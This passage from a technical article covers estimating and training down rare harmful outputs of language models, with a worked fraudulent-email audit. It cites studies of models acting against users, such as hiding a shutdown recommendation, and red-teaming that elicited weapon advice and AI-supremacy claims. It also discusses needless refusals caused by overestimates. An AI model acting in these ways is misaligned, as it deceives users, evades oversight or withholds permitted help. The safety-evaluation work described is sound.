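Overestimates make a trainer keep training against a behaviour after the model is safe enough, which usually causes needless refusals. Overestimates caused by a judge's false positives also change what the model learns. If the false-positive rate is 10<sup>-4</sup>, 99% of the penalties fall on harmless rollouts by the time the failure rate reaches 10<sup>-6</sup>. The model is then mostly learning to avoid whatever the judge misclassifies, which might be crime fiction or questions about medicines.

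Needless refusals are much easier to notice than rare failures. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of ordinary requests, a few hundred prompts will show it, and users will complain. Confirming that a model fails once in 100,000 rollouts rather than once in 10 million takes hundreds of thousands of rollouts. So a developer is likely to find and correct an overestimate that leads to needless refusals, but may not discover an underestimate until the model fails in use. For severe harms, this is a good reason to prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, as long as someone measures refusals separately.

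### When bias is worth accepting

Many researchers would reply that all practical training is biased and that removing the bias often makes results worse. Evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning supports them. Yu and colleagues' best cap beat exact weights by 2.3 percentage points. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to do on its first attempt what it could do on its second, after written feedback. There, dropping the importance weights gave more stable training and better final results than exact or clipped weights, and the paper calls mild bias "benign" compared with the noise.

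In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses of importance weights in GRPO, which are weighting the gradient and deciding when to clip it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with two updates per batch. Removing the weights from the gradient made almost no difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable. With one update per batch, the weights are always 1, so clipping never takes effect, and training eventually collapsed. In these runs, clipping seems to help by keeping the model from changing too fast, and the accuracy of the gradient seems to matter much less.

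The argument is strongest when the model has changed little since it generated the rollouts, because all the weights are then close to 1 and ignoring them introduces only a small error. The weights vary far more when a proposal is built to fail half the time. In the two-mode example, they range from 0.00018 to 10. These experiments also rewarded correct answers, which were common enough to learn from. A maths model loses little if it never learns one rare method of solving a problem, because another method will usually work, but a safety trainer can't ignore a rare failure mode in the same way.

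Bias matters more relative to noise as training gets longer, because over *T* updates a constant bias adds up in proportion to *T*, while independent noise grows only as √*T*. With 1,000 plain rollouts per update and a failure rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, the noise in one update is about ten times the gradient. A biased method that loses 80% of the gradient has a much smaller error at first, but its accumulated error overtakes the accumulated noise from plain rollouts after about 160 updates. This assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant and the noise doesn't destabilise the model first.

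Training can use less compute without introducing bias. *PS-PPO* (2026) does this by training on only the beginning of each response, up to a randomly chosen cut-off. If a token has a one-in-four chance of being kept, its contribution is multiplied by four when it is kept, so the average update stays the same.

The direction of the bias also matters. Suppose the trainer has found examples of both kinds of email and weights the two kinds equally. This overweights mode B, which at first accounts for only a tenth of the failures, so mode A becomes rarer somewhat more slowly than it would with the correct weights. But training still penalises mode B when it accounts for most of the remaining failures.

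## Choosing an estimator and checking the trained model

### Picking a method

A developer with enough compute for plain sampling should use it, because its errors are easy to calculate and it samples each failure mode at the rate the model produces it. For short answers, plain sampling is practical down to a rate of about 10<sup>-5</sup>. For rarer behaviours, the choice of estimator depends on which step takes the most compute and what access the developer has to the model.

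If judging rollouts takes more resources than generating them, the developer can keep using plain rollouts and reduce the labelling. If generating takes more, importance sampling is usually the best option for answers of up to a few hundred tokens, provided the developer can get token probabilities and has a less safe variant of the model. A developer without such a variant can train one, but this is only worthwhile for very rare behaviours. Splitting suits longer rollouts if some score rises well before the failure.

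| Situation | Method | Results so far on language models | Likeliest way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25/*p* rollouts are affordable | Plain sampling | The reference for the other methods | The judge makes mistakes |
| Judging costs more than generating | Cheap judge on every rollout, trusted labels for all flags and a random sample of the rest | By calculation, about 80% fewer labels at 10<sup>-4</sup> | Too few labels on unflagged rollouts |
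| Token probabilities, a less safe variant, short answers | Importance sampling | Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts near 10<sup>-4</sup> | The variant fails in different ways |
| Token probabilities, no variant, a very rare behaviour | Importance sampling from a trained proposal | *Iterative Unalignment* cut computing about 950-fold for single words below 10<sup>-7</sup> | The training signal leaves out some failures |
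| A progress score, and partial rollouts that can be copied | Multilevel splitting | Liu and colleagues needed about half the rollouts near 10<sup>-5</sup> | The score ignores a failure mode |
| Access to text only | Splitting over prompts for graded properties such as length, otherwise plain sampling | Eshra and colleagues reached a few in 10,000 | The prompts look unlike real ones |
| Failures are common in a blend with a less safe model, and judging is expensive | Extrapolation | Reichherzer and colleagues judged a quarter to a third as many rollouts as importance sampling | The trend changes where nobody can measure it |

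None of these methods helps much with a long agent task that has no useful progress score. The developer can instead measure a more common step that the failure requires, such as the agent obtaining a password it was not given. That step's rate is an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Testing the estimator on known rates

A method that worked in a paper may fail on another model, so the developer should first try it on known rates. The easiest test uses behaviours common enough to count. Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method on tokens with rates between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-3</sup>. They developed it on four prompt distributions and kept four others for the final test.

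An estimator that works on common events can still fail on rare ones. Parulekar and Liu's formula for how often extreme activations occur has a setting that controls how quickly their probability falls off. With the value they chose, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one of 12 rare tokens on hexadecimal strings. With a slower fall-off, this happened for none of the 12 tokens, and with a normal distribution it happened for 11.

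Testing an estimator at the rates that matter requires planting a failure that occurs at a known rate. One way is to combine the ordinary model with a modified copy. At the start of each response, a hidden random draw selects the copy with probability 10<sup>-5</sup> and the ordinary model otherwise. If the copy signs half its emails with an invented name that the ordinary model would practically never write, the combined rate is 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. A response's probability under the combination is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two models, so importance sampling still works. Someone other than the person tuning the estimator should choose the rate. Planted failures may still be easier to find than natural ones because they all come from one source.

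The single-word events in *Iterative Unalignment* are a published alternative. The paper computes their reference rates from next-token probabilities, while the methods under test use only whether the word appeared, so a shared error can't explain any agreement between them. For the rarest 50-token events on GPT-2 Small, the reference had a relative error of 0.74%.

The developer should also test the method by leaving a known failure mode out of the examples used to build the proposal. For instance, if the model sometimes writes the deceptive email after a warning, the developer can leave out all examples of that kind and compare the new estimate with the original. If the estimate falls by that mode's share of failures, the method finds only the kinds of failure included in the examples, and it will probably miss unknown kinds too.

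Each test needs many repetitions and a suitable measure of error. The average squared relative error is a poor measure for rare events because an estimator that always returned zero would score 1, which is better than the 100 that plain sampling would score with 1,000 rollouts at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>. *Iterative Unalignment* instead reports the 95th percentile of the error in powers of ten, and treats an estimate of zero as an infinite error. For 60 events with rates below 10<sup>-7</sup>, this 95th percentile averaged 1.17, or a factor of about 15, with 128 rollouts from a trained proposal.

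### Weighing low estimates against high ones

In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu published the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, which lets a developer decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *g*, the loss is

∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>*g*</sup> (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)<sup>−*α*</sup> d*t*.

The integral adds up the distance from the true rate at every value between *p* and *g*, giving small values more weight. It covers smaller values when the estimate is too low than when it is too high, so raising *α* penalises underestimates more. At *α* = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Multiplying the result by *p*<sup>*α*−2</sup> makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same at every true rate.

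The table gives the loss for a true rate of 10<sup>-6</sup>, with *ε* = 3.5 × 10<sup>-12</sup>.

| *α* | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1,065 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 286,000 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |

Parulekar and Liu suggest values of 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products, and 3 to 6 for catastrophic risks. The choice of value reversed the ranking of their splitting method (GA-AMLS) and quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which tends to overestimate. The table shows the average losses over eight prompt distributions.

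| Model | GA-AMLS, *α* = 1.5 | QLD, *α* = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, *α* = 2 | QLD, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,020 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,550 | 857 |

Importance sampling over prompts came last in every column because it often returned zero. A few severe underestimates account for most of GA-AMLS's losses at *α* = 2. On the two-layer model, over 90% of its average loss comes from hexadecimal strings. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster per estimate than GA-AMLS, so on these small models a developer who mainly wants to avoid underestimates would do better with QLD.

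The comparison is less certain for the rarest tokens. At a rate of 10<sup>-9</sup>, the reference is based on about four observed cases and has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest observed cases, GA-AMLS's advantage at *α* = 1.5 shrank. Since *α* can determine which estimator performs best, a developer should choose it before seeing any results.

### Separate estimators for training, monitoring and the audit

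Training removes the failures that its estimator can find, as in the two-mode example, so running the same estimator afterwards would miss the same failures again. The developer should monitor progress with an estimator that finds failures in a different way. If training uses a learned sampler, for instance, the developer could monitor with a steered model or splitting.

The monitor also influences the model once the developer uses it to adjust penalties or decide when to stop training. The final claim should therefore rest on an audit sample of plain rollouts from the finished model, generated from new prompts with the sampling settings that users will get. People, or a judge not used in training, should check these rollouts.

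An audit sample supports only one decision. A model that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing a typical audit. If the developer retrains and audits again after each failed audit, and the model's failure rate doesn't change, the chance of passing at least one of five audits is 23%. Planning for five audits and allowing each a 1% chance of error limits the total to 5%. For a limit of one in a million, each audit that observes no failures then takes 4.6 million rollouts instead of 3 million.

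### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose ten checkpoints each fail once in a million rollouts on average, and the developer draws a million plain rollouts from each. Each checkpoint has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 99%. If the developer chooses that checkpoint, its estimated failure rate will be zero, although it is no safer than the others.

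The bias grows with the noise in the estimates. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 31% below the true rate. If the standard deviation is half a power of ten, which is realistic for rare behaviours, the lowest is typically a sixth of the true rate.

Drawing fresh rollouts from the chosen checkpoint removes this bias, but does not correct for failures that the estimator misses. If one checkpoint fails at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> in a way that the estimator misses, and another fails at 10<sup>-6</sup> in a way that it detects, the developer will choose the first, which is worse. Rerunning the same estimator will not reveal the mistake.

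Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem, called *circular analysis*, in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study. They studied what makes models act against their users' intentions, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. Their first test scenarios typically produced no such behaviour, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. If researchers take a scenario that threatens the model, revise it until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, they should expect less misbehaviour even if the threat had no effect. They selected the version with the threat partly because chance had made its result high.

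Järviniemi and colleagues tried each revision on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen combinations of the factors under study, such as threats and instructions, aiming to raise the average rate across the combinations. They think this protects their comparisons between factors, but they note that the scenarios still came from a search for bad behaviour and may not represent ordinary use.

The same error can make training look effective. Suppose a model fails on 1% of rollouts for each of 1,000 prompts, and a developer runs each prompt 100 times and keeps those with at least four failures. About 18 prompts will qualify by chance. If the developer ran these prompts again, an unchanged model would fail about 1% of the time rather than 4% or more, which would look like a fourfold improvement. To avoid this, the developer should compare fresh rollouts from the old and new models after choosing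 the prompts.

### Searching the trained model for new failures

An estimator built around known failures can miss new ones, so the developer should also search the trained model from scratch. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of queries instead of individual prompts. One category might be "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A language model trained on data derived from 1.4 million public user queries proposes categories, and another writes realistic queries for each. A reward model then scores how badly the target's answers violate a stated principle.

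Rahn and colleagues developed two search methods. One uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to propose higher-scoring categories. The other collects the worst answers so far, uses a strong model to describe what their queries have in common, and tests variations on that description. With 102,400 queries to the target, both methods found much higher-scoring categories than random sampling did. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks when asked for lists of prison survival tools. The researchers also found that questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

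These searches look for the category with the highest average score over 16 queries, rather than measuring a rate. The winning score is too high for the same reason that the lowest checkpoint estimate is too low. To estimate how much a category adds to the overall rate, the developer has to measure the category's failure rate on fresh queries and multiply it by the category's share of real use.

### A worked case

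The numbers in this case are illustrative. A chat model writes a fraudulent email in about one in 10,000 responses to a fixed distribution of requests for help with emails. The developer wants to reduce the rate to below one in a million, with 95% confidence. The responses are about 200 tokens long, and the developer has the model's weights. The budget is 15 million rollouts, which would cost $18,000 at the prices used earlier.

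| Stage | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Measuring the starting rate | 250,000 |
| Testing the estimators | 750,000 |
| Training | 2 million |
| Monitoring ten checkpoints | 1 million |
| Measuring the chosen checkpoint again | 500,000 |
| Searching for new failures | 500,000 |
| Audit | 10 million |

The plain sample at the start contains 27 failures, a rate of 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. In six of the 27, the model warns the user before writing the email.

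Training uses 1,000 updates of 2,000 rollouts each. With plain rollouts, 18% of updates would include a failure if the model failed at the starting rate, but only 0.2% would at the target rate. The developer therefore trains a sampler alongside the model, as Zhao and colleagues did, and tracks needless refusals separately. For monitoring, the developer uses importance sampling from a mixture of a steered model and a model given an added instruction to comply.

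In the preliminary tests, the monitor's estimates are within a factor of two of direct counts on older checkpoints that fail 0.1% to 1% of the time. On a failure planted at a rate of 10<sup>-6</sup>, 19 of 20 runs give estimates within a factor of four of that rate. But when the developer builds the proposals without emails that follow a warning, the estimate falls by a fifth, so the monitor can't be trusted to discover new failure modes.

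After training, the lowest of the ten checkpoint estimates is 1.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Fresh rollouts from that checkpoint give 2.4 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. A new search then finds that the model fails one time in 500 when someone asks for sample scam emails to train staff. Such requests make up one in 20,000 of the distribution, so they add 10<sup>-7</sup> to the overall rate. The audit hasn't begun, so the developer could still train on these requests and choose a new checkpoint, but decides to proceed.

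The audit depends on how many failures the judge misses. The judge flagged 95 of 100 failures that people had found by reading the sampler's output, so it probably flags at least 89% of failures. The developer decides in advance to draw 10 million rollouts, each on a new prompt, have people reread every rollout the judge flags, and pass the model if they confirm at most three failures. If the monitor's estimate is right, the model has an 80% chance of passing. A run of 4.2 million rollouts with no confirmed failures would support the same claim, but the model would have only a 39% chance of passing that test.

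The audit finds two failures. After allowing for failures the judge may have missed, the best estimate is 2.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> and the upper limit is 8.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the model writes a fraudulent email less than once in a million responses on this distribution of requests, at these sampling settings and by this definition of fraud. This assumes that the judge catches the trained model's failures as reliably as it caught the sampler's. At a million such requests a day, the best estimate implies about one fraudulent email every five days.

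The claim does not cover attackers, a different mix of requests or any single prompt, and further training would require a new audit. The same audit of an agent that cost a dollar per rollout would cost $10 million. A developer who could afford only 30,000 rollouts could claim only that the rate is below one in 10,000, even if none of them failed. The developer could still publish the monitor's lower estimate along with its test results, but could not present it as an upper limit.
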